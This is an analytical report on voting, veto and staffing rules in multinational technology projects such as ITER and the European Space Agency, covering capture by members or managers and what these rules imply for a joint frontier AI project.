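# Voting, veto and staffing rules in multinational technology projects, and what they imply for a joint frontier AI project

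## How a joint project can fall under the control of one member or of its managers

In a multinational technology project, several states jointly fund, staff and govern the development of a technology. Governments have built fusion experiments, rockets, airliners and communications satellites this way, often because the work cost more than any of them wanted to spend alone. The project's members are states, or bodies such as Euratom that act for states. They vote in a governing body, which is a council or board. If the project is an international organisation, they also appoint a director-general to run the staff. A founding agreement and a set of staff rules determine how members vote, what each one pays, who gets the jobs and who may see which information.

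A member of a joint project may pay for years and share its laboratories' secrets, then find that another member, or the executives the members jointly hired, decides what the project does and who gets the result. The founders of five projects handled this risk in very different ways: ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France; the European Space Agency; Airbus; the secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system.

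The experience of multinational technology projects bears on recent proposals for governments to develop advanced AI jointly, such as the plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) modelled on Intelsat in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A frontier AI project trains models at least as capable as any in existence, which takes very large amounts of computing power and scarce specialist staff. Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, a trained model can be run by anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that make it up, and has enough computers. It can also do the work of the project's staff.

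### Two kinds of capture

Capture by a member occurs when one member steers the project's decisions, or takes its product, against the agreed rules or the other members' interests. Capture by management occurs when a small group of executives or staff steers the project and the governing body cannot effectively control them. Critics have accused the same organisations of both. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, describes protesters who see the World Trade Organization (WTO), the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as runaway bureaucracies run by career economists. Other critics say powerful states use the same three bodies to exploit poor ones.

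The two complaints call for opposite remedies. A member that fears the staff wants a governing body that can act quickly and dismiss people, while a member that fears a dominant partner wants the power to stop that body from acting.

Vetoes most clearly show the conflict between preventing one member from dominating and keeping control of the managers. Suppose that seven members each hold a veto over every decision, including the dismissal of the director-general. No member can force its plans on the rest, but the director-general can keep the post with the support of only one government, even if the other six want to dismiss them. Tsebelis makes a similar argument about national governments in *Veto Players*: the more actors who can block a change, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change policy and the more independence judges and bureaucrats have. The European Court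 of Justice made some of its boldest rulings between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, when any one government could in practice block laws that would have overruled it.

Without the vetoes, the governing body can easily discipline its managers, but a member that holds most of the votes can then do so alone.

### What the rules allocate

The rules of a joint project divide votes, money, posts and information among its members, and a member with a small share of one may have a large share of another.

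A member's voting power is often tied to how much it pays. In the IMF, each country's quota governs how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has (Petróczy 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). Even without votes, a large payer can influence a project by threatening to stop paying. A member that makes an in-kind contribution, supplying components or people instead of cash, may also keep the factory and the know-how at home.

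The people who hold the project's posts draft the budget, pick the contractors and brief the council. Staff on secondment raise a question of loyalty, because their home government or institute still employs them and they will one day return to it. Control also depends on access to information, including the accounts, designs and test results. In a frontier AI project, this information includes the model weights, and a member that can copy them has less need to win a vote.

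### The main voting rules

The United Nations General Assembly and the WTO use one member, one vote, so the smallest state has as many votes as the largest. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually in line with what they pay or use. ITER's treaty, for example, ties votes to contributions. Large contributors like weighted voting because without it a majority of small contributors could decide how to spend the large contributors' money.

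Either system needs a threshold. This can be a simple majority, which is anything over half, or a qualified majority, which is a higher share, such as two thirds or the 85 per cent of votes that the IMF requires for its most important decisions. Founders can also set the threshold with a particular member in mind. Intelsat's founders set theirs so that the United States could not pass a decision without some of its partners' votes.

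A head-count rule adds a second test by requiring a minimum number of members to agree, whatever their combined votes. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*, a reform of the Fund's Executive Board needed acceptance by three fifths of the members (113 of 189) who together held 85 per cent of the total votes. The vote threshold protected the big contributors, and the head count prevented a few rich countries from rewriting the rules among themselves.

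When decisions require unanimity, every member has a veto, so a single state can form a blocking minority, a group with enough votes to stop a decision.

### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a very bad measure of its influence. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) describes what it calls a famous example, in which A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. B and C have only 50 votes together, so each needs A's support to pass anything. B therefore has no more power to pass a proposal than C does, despite having 48 more votes.

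The Banzhaf index, the best-known voting power index, quantifies this observation. One lists every coalition with enough votes to win and, in each, marks as critical the members whose departure would make it lose.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

In the coalition of all three, the remaining members still have enough votes if B leaves (51) or C leaves (99), but they fall one vote short if A leaves. Across all the winning coalitions, A is therefore critical three times and B and C once each, for a total of five. A member's index is its own count divided by that total, which gives A 60 per cent and B and C 20 per cent each, even though B has 48 more votes than C.

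The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the founders raise it from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win together, so every winning coalition needs both A and B, and C's vote never matters.

| Threshold | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) | Winning combinations, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 |
| 52 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 100 (unanimity) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 |

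The last column shows how many of the eight possible combinations of members, including the empty one, can pass a decision. Higher thresholds bring A down but also make it harder for the members to decide anything.

The voting rules of the European Economic Community (EEC) had the same flaw. From 1958 to 1972, its Council of Ministers gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. Decisions on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that textbooks usually leave out the rest of the treaty article, which also required four of the six states to agree when there was no Commission proposal.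 In those cases, Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg, so the head-count rule gave it some influence.

The IMF is a lending institution, not a technology project, but scholars have analysed its votes unusually closely. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes in the Board of Governors, the Fund's highest body, and 23.26 per cent of the voting power when the threshold for a decision is half the votes. Japan, with 6.14 per cent of the votes, has 5.54 per cent of the power. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the two countries have the same voting power, 2.91 per cent. This is because few coalitions reach 85 per cent, and most of those that do have so few votes to spare that losing almost any large member would take them below the threshold.

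At 85 per cent the United States can still block any decision alone, since all the other members together hold only 83.51 per cent. The index combines the power to stop a decision with the power to get one through, and these matter differently for capture. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, measured them separately, using methods from the sociologist James Coleman, and concluded that the 85 per cent rule in effect reduces American power to a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation when the Fund was designed, had warned the Americans of this in 1943, when they expected about a third of the votes and wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions. He replied that a small group, such as the gold-producing countries, could use the same rule to block the United States.

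A high voting threshold protects a joint project well against a large member that wants to push its own programme through, but does little against one that is content with delay or that holds up a budget until it gets something in return. It also makes decisions much harder to pass. Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58 per cent would bring the United States' voting power to 16.94 per cent, close to its share of the votes, but only about 26 per cent of all possible coalitions could then pass a decision, compared with roughly half under a simple majority.

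All of these numbers rest on the assumption that members vote independently and that every combination of members is equally likely, which is not how allies behave. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* also models the Council with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voting as a bloc, whose position is decided by a majority vote among the three. Luxembourg's power then equals that of Belgium or the Netherlands and is half of Germany's. An index is best used to check a draft treaty for worthless votes and accidental vetoes. It cannot predict who will prevail once members start making deals.

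### Managers and what they know

A council of ministry officials cannot design a reactor, so the members hire people who can. Political scientists call this delegation. Hawkins and colleagues define it as a conditional grant of authority that the members can take back. They call it agency slack when the people hired act independently in ways the members do not want, either by working less hard than they should or by shifting policy towards their own preferences.

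Managers soon know more about the project than the members do, including whether a delay was avoidable and which options they dropped before the council met. The IMF's Executive Board, which is responsible for the Fund's daily business, usually meets several times a week, far more often than most governing bodies, but by the IMF's own description it still works largely from papers that management and staff prepare. Such a board can reject a proposal, but it will struggle to ask for an option that nobody has mentioned. Members' formal control therefore depends on what they know, and having enough votes to dismiss the director-general is of little use if they don't know they have a reason to.

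Members have three main ways to control a project's staff: screening them before appointment, monitoring them at work and punishing them afterwards. Screening depends on who controls appointments, monitoring on access to information, and punishment on votes and money. Hawkins and colleagues point out that staff with a wide mandate can still be tightly controlled. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little real independence because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. Such pressure restrains the staff, but it also lets the strongest members direct them. Supervision also takes time and money, which Hawkins and colleagues count among the drawbacks of delegating.

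Some comparative evidence links staffing rules to agency slack. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) examines sixteen United Nations institutions and identifies two combinations of conditions that lead to slack. Both include staffing rules that favour the organisation over its members, combined either with wide access to outside parties or with extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. Sixteen cases cannot show how large the effect of these rules is.

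### Influence outside the rules

*Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of the IMF, the WTO and the European Union by the political scientist Randall Stone, argues that powerful states accept formal rules in ordinary times but bypass them when the stakes are high. The discussion so far has assumed that members follow the procedure.

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, separates three sources of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power comes from having a good alternative outside the organisation that would hurt the other members if the state took it. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the chief executive or shaping the agenda before a meeting. A state with a good alternative cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests.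 The members therefore strike a bargain, seldom explicit, in which the weaker states get more formal control than their strength would earn them and the powerful state gets its way on the few matters it cares about most. The bargain fails if the powerful state overrides the rules so often that the others have no reason to stay, or if the rules bind it so tightly that it leaves.

In 1965 France boycotted meetings of the EEC's Council. Under the compromise that ended the crisis in 1966, whenever a decision would harm a member's vital interests, talks would continue until every member could accept the outcome. In practice this gave each member a veto, although the treaty's voting rules remained in place.

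Scholars disagree about how much the formal rules matter. Stone observes that many organisations never vote, or almost always vote unanimously, and doubts that models of majority voting can measure what powerful countries get. Leech grants that the IMF very rarely calls a vote, but argues that members bargain in the knowledge of who would win one. Leech's point holds best for routine business, where no member would leave over the result. A member that can credibly threaten to leave and build the technology alone can demand more than its votes would win. Stone reports that Kleine, a contributor to the same journal issue, traces informal practice in European lawmaking mainly to the need to accommodate governments in political difficulty at home, rather than to powerful countries.

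An organisation's design affects how easily a powerful state can influence it informally. Stone expects informal influence to be hardest where judges decide, because they must give legal reasons, and easiest where executives have wide discretion. A technology project relies heavily on executive discretion, since most of its decisions are technical and someone has to make them quickly.

Capture by managers and capture by one member can also occur together. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone argues that the IMF's weak Executive Board and strong management preserve a back channel through which the United States can control the Fund. The other members may think the managers have escaped the board's control, when the managers are in fact taking direction from one government.

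## ITER: seven members, unanimity on the largest decisions and a weak centre

ITER is an experimental reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as a source of energy. Seven members are building it: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They signed the founding treaty in November 2006. The ITER Organization, which employs the central staff and assembles the machine, came into being in October 2007.

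The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives each of the seven members a veto over the largest decisions, including the choice of director-general. It leaves most of the money and manufacturing with the members' own agencies. As a result, no member can easily take ITER over, but the director-general has often struggled to run it.

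### Decisions that need all seven members

The ITER Council governs ITER and normally meets twice a year. Article 6 of the Agreement lists the decisions that require unanimity. On everything else, the members must try to reach consensus, and they vote if they fail.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the director-general, or extending the term | Unanimity |
| Staff regulations, main management structure and size of the staff | Unanimity |
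| Total budget for each phase, and any change in cost shares | Unanimity |
| Admitting new members and recommending treaty amendments | Unanimity |
| The weighted voting system itself | Unanimity |
| Senior staff appointments, annual budget and accounts | Weighted vote if consensus fails |
| Moving the supply of components from one member to another | Weighted vote if consensus fails, plus the consent of the members concerned |
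| Safety, licensing and environmental protection | Weighted vote if consensus fails, plus Euratom's agreement |

ITER's budget rules are a compromise between control and speed. Every member must approve the total budget for a phase and the range within which it can later be adjusted. Within that range, members can set each year's budget by weighted vote, so no single government can veto annual spending it has already accepted in principle.

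The rule on the director-general is more troublesome. Dismissal requires unanimity, so one friendly government can keep a failing director-general in office until the five-year term ends. The Council can extend the term once, for up to five more years, but that also requires unanimity, so any one government can refuse a successful director-general a second term. A director-general who wants to stay therefore has good reason not to offend any member, but the job includes telling members that their components are late.

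Euratom, which the Agreement calls the "Host Party", has an extra right because the reactor stands on European soil. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, and the Council needs Euratom's agreement to decide these matters. France, the "Host State", has no separate seat on the Council, but its nuclear regulator can withhold approvals the project needs. In the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025), the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, wrote that detailed discussions had gone a long way towards restoring the regulator's confidence in the project. A host state can therefore strongly influence a joint project through its ordinary laws, whatever the voting rules.

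### The weighted vote

The Agreement requires only that members' votes reflect their contributions and leaves the numbers to the Council's rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the memorandum in which it asked EU governments to approve the treaty, gives the numbers from the draft rules, with one set for construction and another for operation.

During construction, Euratom has three votes and each of the other six members has one. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so Euratom can pass a proposal with any three partners, while the other six can outvote Euratom only if they all agree. Blocking a decision takes four votes, which means either Euratom and one ally or four of the other six members.

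The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting the coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that its departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Euratom is critical in 41 coalitions, of which 20 include three of the six other members, 15 include four and 6 include five. It is not critical when all six join it, because they can win without it. Each other member is critical in 11 coalitions, made up of the 10 that contain Euratom, itself and two more members, and the one that contains all six without Euratom. The total is 41 plus six times 11, or 107, so Euratom has 38 per cent of the voting power and each other member has about 10 per cent.

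Euratom's share of the construction cost is larger than its share of the votes. It bears five elevenths of the cost, about 45 per cent, and each other member bears one eleventh. If the founders had copied those shares, Euratom would have had five votes out of eleven. With a simple majority of six, it could then have passed anything with one ally, and its Banzhaf share would have been 84 per cent. The founders instead gave it three votes out of nine and set the threshold at two thirds, which cut that figure by more than half. The European Commission said the system respects members' contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member", which is a fair description on these numbers.

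In the operation phase, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States have three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia have two each. A decision needs 11 of the 20 votes and the support of at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States together pay 60 per cent of the operating costs and have 12 votes, but they still need the support of a fourth member.

Under that rule, Japan and the United States, with three votes each, have exactly the same voting power as the four members with two. Any coalition of Euratom and three others has at least 12 votes, so only the head count matters when Euratom is in favour. If Euratom is against, any five of the other six members have at least 11 votes, while no four have more than 10. In both cases the result depends only on how many of the other six agree, not on which ones.

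| Operation phase | Euratom | Japan and the US (each) | The other four (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of costs | 34% | 13% | 10% |
| Share of votes | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Voting power if 11 votes were enough | 38% | 14% | 9% |
| Voting power with the four-member rule | 28% | 12% | 12% |

Euratom also loses some blocking power when the reactor starts running. It will need two allies instead of one to block a decision, because any five of the other six members can pass a proposal over its objection.

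These weights come from a draft, and the Council may have changed them since. A change is unlikely for the construction phase, because any member that lost by it would have to consent, and the cost shares behind the weights are the same. The ITER Organization's 2024 accounts still list them as 45.46 per cent for Euratom and 9.09 per cent for each of the others.

### Leaving, and refusing to leave

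A member that is outvoted or loses interest cannot leave quickly or free itself of all its financial obligations. Article 26 of the Agreement barred members from giving notice until October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so a government that gave notice in 2026 would leave at the end of 2027. It would still owe its contribution to construction costs and, if it left once the reactor was running, its share of the dismantling costs. Euratom, as the host, cannot withdraw.

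These terms weaken a powerful member's threat to leave, because a government that must pay for the reactor even if it leaves saves little by leaving. But they only work if the departing government pays what it owes. Disputes go to consultation and then to mediation, and go to arbitration only if the parties agree.

The Agreement also contains no clause for expelling a member or suspending its vote. Adding one would take an amendment, which every member must ratify, including the member the others wanted to expel.

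Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested this. The EU has excluded Russian institutions from its Horizon Europe research programme, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has suspended Russia's observer status, but Russia remains a full member of ITER. According to Business AM's *Pourquoi la Russie continue de participer au projet de fusion nucléaire ITER* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the treaty prevents the EU from forcing Russia out, and the reactor needs Russian hardware. Russia supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, and coils for the magnets that control it. Members of the European Parliament have asked the EU's energy commissioner for a strategy to end this dependence.

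The other members may see Russia's position as a failure of the rules or as proof that the rules work. If the treaty had let six members expel the seventh, they could also have expelled a member over a lesser quarrel after it had spent billions. Russia's continued presence shows how much protection a member gets from having a veto over amendments and making parts that the others need.

### Who fills the posts

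The members bargained over jobs before the organisation existed. By December 2003 the negotiations were deadlocked between a European site at Cadarache in France and a Japanese site at Rokkasho. In Moscow in June 2005 the members chose Cadarache, and Japan received substantial concessions in return. According to the European Commission, Euratom agreed to support a Japanese nominee for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share of the costs would justify. It also agreed to transfer to Japanese suppliers some of the components it had been due to provide, worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost. Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into related fusion work in Japan.

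Euratom kept its promise on the top job, and Kaname Ikeda and then Osamu Motojima, both Japanese, led the organisation until 2015. Japanese industry also seems to have received the promised work. According to the ITER Organization (2025), Japan accounted for about 20 per cent of the value of all components and other in-kind contributions credited by the end of 2024, roughly twice its share of the construction cost. If Japan ever got the extra staff posts, it did not keep them. At the end of 2025 it had 58 of the organisation's 1,092 staff, or 5.3 per cent.

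The Agreement requires the director-general to choose staff for their qualifications, but also to consider whether each member has a suitable share of the posts given what it contributes. The ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* shows how much the members' shares of posts now differ from their shares of contributions.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff, end of 2025 | Share of staff | Project associates |
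|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom (Europe) | 45.5% | 684 | 62.6% | 25 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 9.4% | 16 |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 9.2% | 15 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6.7% | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5.3% | 5 |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 3.8% | 0 |
| India | 9.1% | 19 | 1.7% | 152 |

Another 13 staff come from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If posts were allocated in proportion to members' payments, Europeans would hold far fewer and Americans more than twice as many. Much of the gap probably exists because moving to the site in Provence is easier for a French or Italian engineer than for one from Tennessee or Gujarat. Management has been trying to narrow it. The share of non-EU staff rose from 30.8 to 36.2 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, and 69 per cent of recruits in 2025 were non-EU.

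The treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids members to try to influence them. Posts also differ in importance, and the Council appoints the senior staff. The table therefore does not measure European control. But people from the same ministries and laboratories tend to know one another, and a government with 684 nationals on the staff will probably hear about problems sooner than one with 19.

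Under the draft staff rules of 2006, the ITER Organization would directly employ only about half its staff, and the members would second the rest. At the end of 2025, only five of its 1,092 staff were on secondment. Almost everyone else works for the organisation on a contract of up to five years and depends on the director-general for renewal. The move away from secondment has therefore made the staff less dependent on the members and more dependent on management.

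Secondment has partly returned through the project associate scheme. Project associates are employees of a member's laboratories, universities or companies who work on ITER under an agreement between the organisation and their home institute. The ITER Organization set up the scheme to use people more flexibly and to strengthen its ties with such institutes. Of the 219 associates at the end of 2025, 152 (69 per cent) came from India. India accounts for 1.7 per cent of staff, but 13 per cent of staff and associates combined. The United States has no associates, so counting them makes its share even smaller. Staff figures alone therefore give a badly misleading picture of which governments have people inside the project.

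### Seven agencies and one director-general

ITER's greatest weakness has been the division of labour between the centre and the members. The ITER Organization designs the reactor, assembles it and answers to the French regulator for its safety, while the members make most of the parts. According to the European Commission, the members were to provide in kind more than 80 per cent of the resources for construction, with the components split into about 90 packages. Each member works through a domestic agency, a separate legal entity that contracts with and pays manufacturers. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy.

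Suppose engineers in France find that a small change to one component would save months of assembly work. One member's agency supplies that component, with a budget from its own government and a signed contract with a manufacturer, which will charge extra for the change. According to its accounts, the ITER Organization credits in-kind contributions at values agreed in advance, so the member gets no additional credit for spending more. The agency would therefore bear the cost of a change that benefits the whole project.

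If the agency refuses, the director-general has few ways to insist, because only the member's government can dismiss the agency's head or cut its budget. The dispute can go to the Council, but under Article 6 the Council may move work between members only if the members concerned consent. Article 13 gives the centre a field team in each member's territory to monitor quality and schedules. The team can report that a factory is running late but cannot give the factory orders.

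The members chose this system for understandable reasons. Each wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, and parliaments are more willing to pay for work at home than to send cash to France. The system also makes the project difficult to capture. No member has the knowledge or the factories to make the whole machine, and a director-general who holds little of the money cannot take the project in a direction that the members dislike. However, the system makes it harder to settle technical disputes quickly, and these are common because the reactor's parts have to fit together to within millimetres.

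### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

The Council has one source of information that does not pass through management. Article 18 of the Agreement requires it to appoint an independent management assessor every two years. The assessor may see any record and speak to anyone on the staff, takes no instructions from any member and reports only to the Council.

In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, assessed the project and found serious failures of leadership, management and governance. Its recommendations included replacing the director-general sooner than planned, reducing the number of senior managers, simplifying the bureaucracy and aligning the interests of the domestic agencies with those of the centre. The Council restricted the report's circulation, and most outsiders first learned of its contents from a *New Yorker*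 article in February 2014.

An assessor who reports only to the Council can be blunter than one who reports publicly. But the Council was part of the problem the assessor described, and it decided who could read the assessment. National parliaments, which were paying for the reactor, had no right to see it.

The Council agreed on a plan of action in 2014 and began looking for a new director-general. It chose Bernard Bigot, the head of France's atomic energy commission, who accepted on condition that he had full authority to make decisions. After he took over in March 2015, the heads of the seven domestic agencies joined him on an executive board, and staff from the centre and the agencies worked in joint teams. A reserve fund allowed the centre to pay for design changes, so agencies no longer had to choose between protecting their own budgets and helping the project.

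The fund dealt directly with the incentive to refuse changes. The rest of the package relied on goodwill, because the members did not rewrite the treaty. The domestic agencies still belonged to their governments, and Bigot's authority lasted only as long as those governments accepted it. The members gave the director-general this much power only after the project was in serious trouble and a candidate had made it a condition of taking the job.

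It is hard to say how much the reforms achieved. By late 2022, when Barabaschi took over, the project had publicly acknowledged that the plan it had followed since 2016 was no longer feasible. The foreword to the ITER Organization's 2023 accounts attributes this to delays in assembly, difficulties in demonstrating nuclear safety and the need to repair defective components. Some of those problems might have arisen however the project was governed. Barabaschi presented a new plan in June 2024 to the Council, which adopted the plan's overall approach that November. The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of its new schedule and spending less than planned.

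### Who may use the results

The treaty's annex on information and intellectual property is meant to prevent any member from keeping to itself knowledge that the others helped pay for. Its rules depend on who created the knowledge and what the recipient wants to do with it.

A member, its agency or one of its contractors may own what it invents in the course of ITER work. Under the Agreement, the member must give the other members and the ITER Organization a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages it to make a deal. The organisation owns anything invented by its own staff, including those on secondment, and licenses it to all members equally.

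Companies also bring know-how that they had before ITER, and the obligations to share it are weaker. If a supplier builds a trade secret into a component, the organisation must get a licence that allows it to build, run and repair the reactor. The other members have no such right, and the supplying member need only use its "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished item. A member could therefore help to pay for a component and still be unable to make one itself.

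Article 20 contains a broader exception, under which no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its national export controls. Each government writes its own export controls, so each can in effect withdraw a technology from the sharing rules by changing its domestic law. The exception probably made the treaty possible, since the United States, China and Russia were unlikely to promise to share nuclear-related technology without it. But it also makes the equal access in the annex depend on the export controls of the most cautious government.

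A government that leaves ITER keeps its licences to use what the project produced while it was a member. This matters less for a reactor than it would for a frontier AI model, because a country with a licence to build a superconducting coil still needs a factory and people who know how to wind one.

Members also have equal access to information about the organisation's finances. Each has one seat on the Financial Audit Board, whose auditors must be independent of their governments. In April 2025, three years into the war in Ukraine, a Russian auditor signed the 2024 accounts alongside colleagues from the EU and the United States.

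### The shortfall of 2026

In June 2026 the Council told the director-general to cut costs and staff because the members were going to pay less than planned. The fullest account is Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a protest letter from three unions that represent staff of the European Commission and of Fusion for Energy. The unions are taking sides, but they quote internal messages with dates and times, and much of what they report is specific enough for ITER to refute if it is wrong.

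According to the unions, Barabaschi told the staff on 1 July that the Council had agreed to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20 per cent of annual income. He expected to cut staff positions by 6 to 8 per cent, or 65 to 87 of the posts that existed at the end of 2025. Management also planned to defer work on about twenty systems to reduce other payments by about €200 million by the end of 2028.

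The Council changed the staff regulations at the same meeting, just before the cuts began. The unions report that notice periods fell from nine months to three in the body of their letter, but from six months to four in a table comparing the old and new rules. The table is more likely to be right, since staff given notice on 31 July had contracts ending on 30 November. The maximum compensation for losing a post also fell, from twelve months' pay to eight. People with twelve or more years of service lost a third of their combined notice and compensation.

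ITER's public statements are much more positive. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), a press release issued the day the meeting ended, praises the project's progress and records the members' "strong commitment to actively supporting the ITER Project's success". Neither the press release nor *38th ITER Council* (2026), the organization's news item on the same meeting, mentions a shortfall, job cuts or new notice periods, so someone who relied on ITER's announcements would not have known that a fifth of its income was in doubt.

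It is not publicly clear which members fell short. The unions blame reduced cash contributions from "several Members" between 2026 and 2028 but do not name them. In 2024, according to the ITER Organization, Euratom paid €160 million in cash, the United States and China about €61 million each, India €40 million, South Korea €39 million, Russia €25 million and Japan €24 million. A low cash payment does not show that a member was behind, because members provide different mixes of cash and components.

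Euratom could have blocked the shorter notice periods alone, because the treaty requires unanimity on staff regulations. According to the unions, it voted in favour along with everyone else. Their letter suggests that the Commission, which speaks for Euratom in the Council, has defended itself by saying it has no veto. A veto protects people who have no vote, such as the staff, only if a member is willing to use it.

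The episode also shows that the Council may know little about the organisation's finances. In November 2025, seven months before the cuts, Euratom asked management to disclose any unspent or accumulating funds and any financial buffers. The unions do not know whether Euratom got an answer. If it did not, the members ordered job cuts without knowing how much the organisation had in reserve, even though they all sit on its audit board.

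The main lesson of the shortfall is that a member can restrain the project without winning a vote, by failing to pay its share. Every member had agreed to the total budget, and a weighted vote can adopt the annual one over a member's objections, but neither decision ensures that members pay. The treaty does not suspend the vote of a member that fails to pay, so the governments that caused the shortfall kept their full say over which work to postpone and whose jobs to cut.

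## The European Space Agency: equal votes, optional programmes and contracts in return for payment

The European Space Agency (ESA), which builds Europe's scientific satellites, space probes and rockets, gives each member one vote, whatever it pays. A member that stops paying can lose its vote, which cannot happen at ITER. Members can stay out of most of the agency's programmes. Each member can expect its companies to receive a share of the contracts roughly proportional to what it pays, a rule known as geographical return.

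These rules come from the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency*, concluded in Paris in May 1975 and published by the United Nations in 1983. ESA now has 23 members.

### What ESA took from its predecessors

ESA replaced two organisations from the 1960s. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) built scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) tried to build a rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Each government largely managed its own stage, and Europa never put a satellite into orbit. ELDO was already winding up its programmes when the diplomats met in Paris.

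ESA's founders centralised contracting. Members pay in money, and the director-general places contracts with companies, which answer directly to ESA if they deliver late. ITER's members, by contrast, supply most of the parts themselves.

ESA's optional programmes grew out of a compromise at ESRO. In December 1971 its members settled a long quarrel over priorities by requiring every government to fund science and letting each choose which practical satellites to support, such as those for weather and communications. The Convention made this arrangement permanent. The founders evidently worried that too few governments would sign up, because a resolution attached to the Convention asked them to start enough optional programmes to keep ESA viable.

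### One vote each

At a meeting of ministers in Bremen in November 2025, Germany pledged €5.07 billion, according to Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025). Portugal pledged €204.8 million, according to Portugal Space's *Learn about Portugal's subscription to the ESA Ministerial* (2025). Germany pledged about 25 times as much as Portugal, but each country has one vote in the Council, ESA's governing body.

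Under Article XI of the Convention, a member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year. The same test applies within each programme, but a member that fails it there loses its vote only on that programme. Two thirds of all members can let it vote anyway if they think the cause was beyond its control. A government that withheld a fifth of a constant annual bill each year would lose its vote only in the sixth year. For more serious failures, two thirds of the members can expel a government, a power ITER's members lack.

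The required majority depends on the decision.

| Majority required | Votes needed with 23 members | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 23 | Five-year funding of mandatory activities, new members, cooperation with outside states, treaty amendments |
| Two thirds of all members | 16 | Appointing or dismissing the director-general and senior managers, annual general budget, staff regulations, expelling a member |
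| Majority of all members | 12 | Approving mandatory activities, accepting an optional programme |
| Majority of members present and voting | Varies | Anything for which the Convention sets no other rule |

Eight governments can keep an unpopular director-general in office, whereas at ITER one is enough. A director-general of ESA can therefore offend a few members, even large ones, without losing the job. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom pledged about 70 per cent of the money in Bremen, but their five votes cannot block a two-thirds decision. The other 18 members could in principle appoint a director-general whom all five opposed. They are unlikely to try, because the five could respond by putting less money into optional programmes.

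Every member has a veto over the funding of mandatory activities, so any one government can hold down the science budget. The Council sets this funding for five years at a time and reviews it towards the end of the third year. In Bremen the members agreed to raise science spending by 3.5 per cent a year on top of inflation, according to ESA (2025). However, the veto covers only a small part of the agency's budget. About 80 per cent of the budget proposed for Bremen was for optional programmes, according to isstracker.pl's *ESA on good track to secure funding despite notes of caution*.

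### Stepping aside instead of blocking

Mandatory activities consist of the science programme and basic work such as studies of future projects and technology research. Members pay for them in proportion to national income, averaged over three years, and no member has to pay more than 25 per cent of the total. Optional programmes cover most of the rest, including rockets, communications satellites and human spaceflight. The Convention suggests a similar scale for these, but the participants can agree on another. In practice, each government decides how much to pay, as ESA's *Funding* explains.

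At least 12 of the 23 Council members must first agree that ESA may run an optional programme. Any member then has three months to declare that it is not interested. The remaining members write a declaration setting out the programme's phases, timetable, expected cost and each participant's share. From then on, only participants vote on matters that concern the programme alone.

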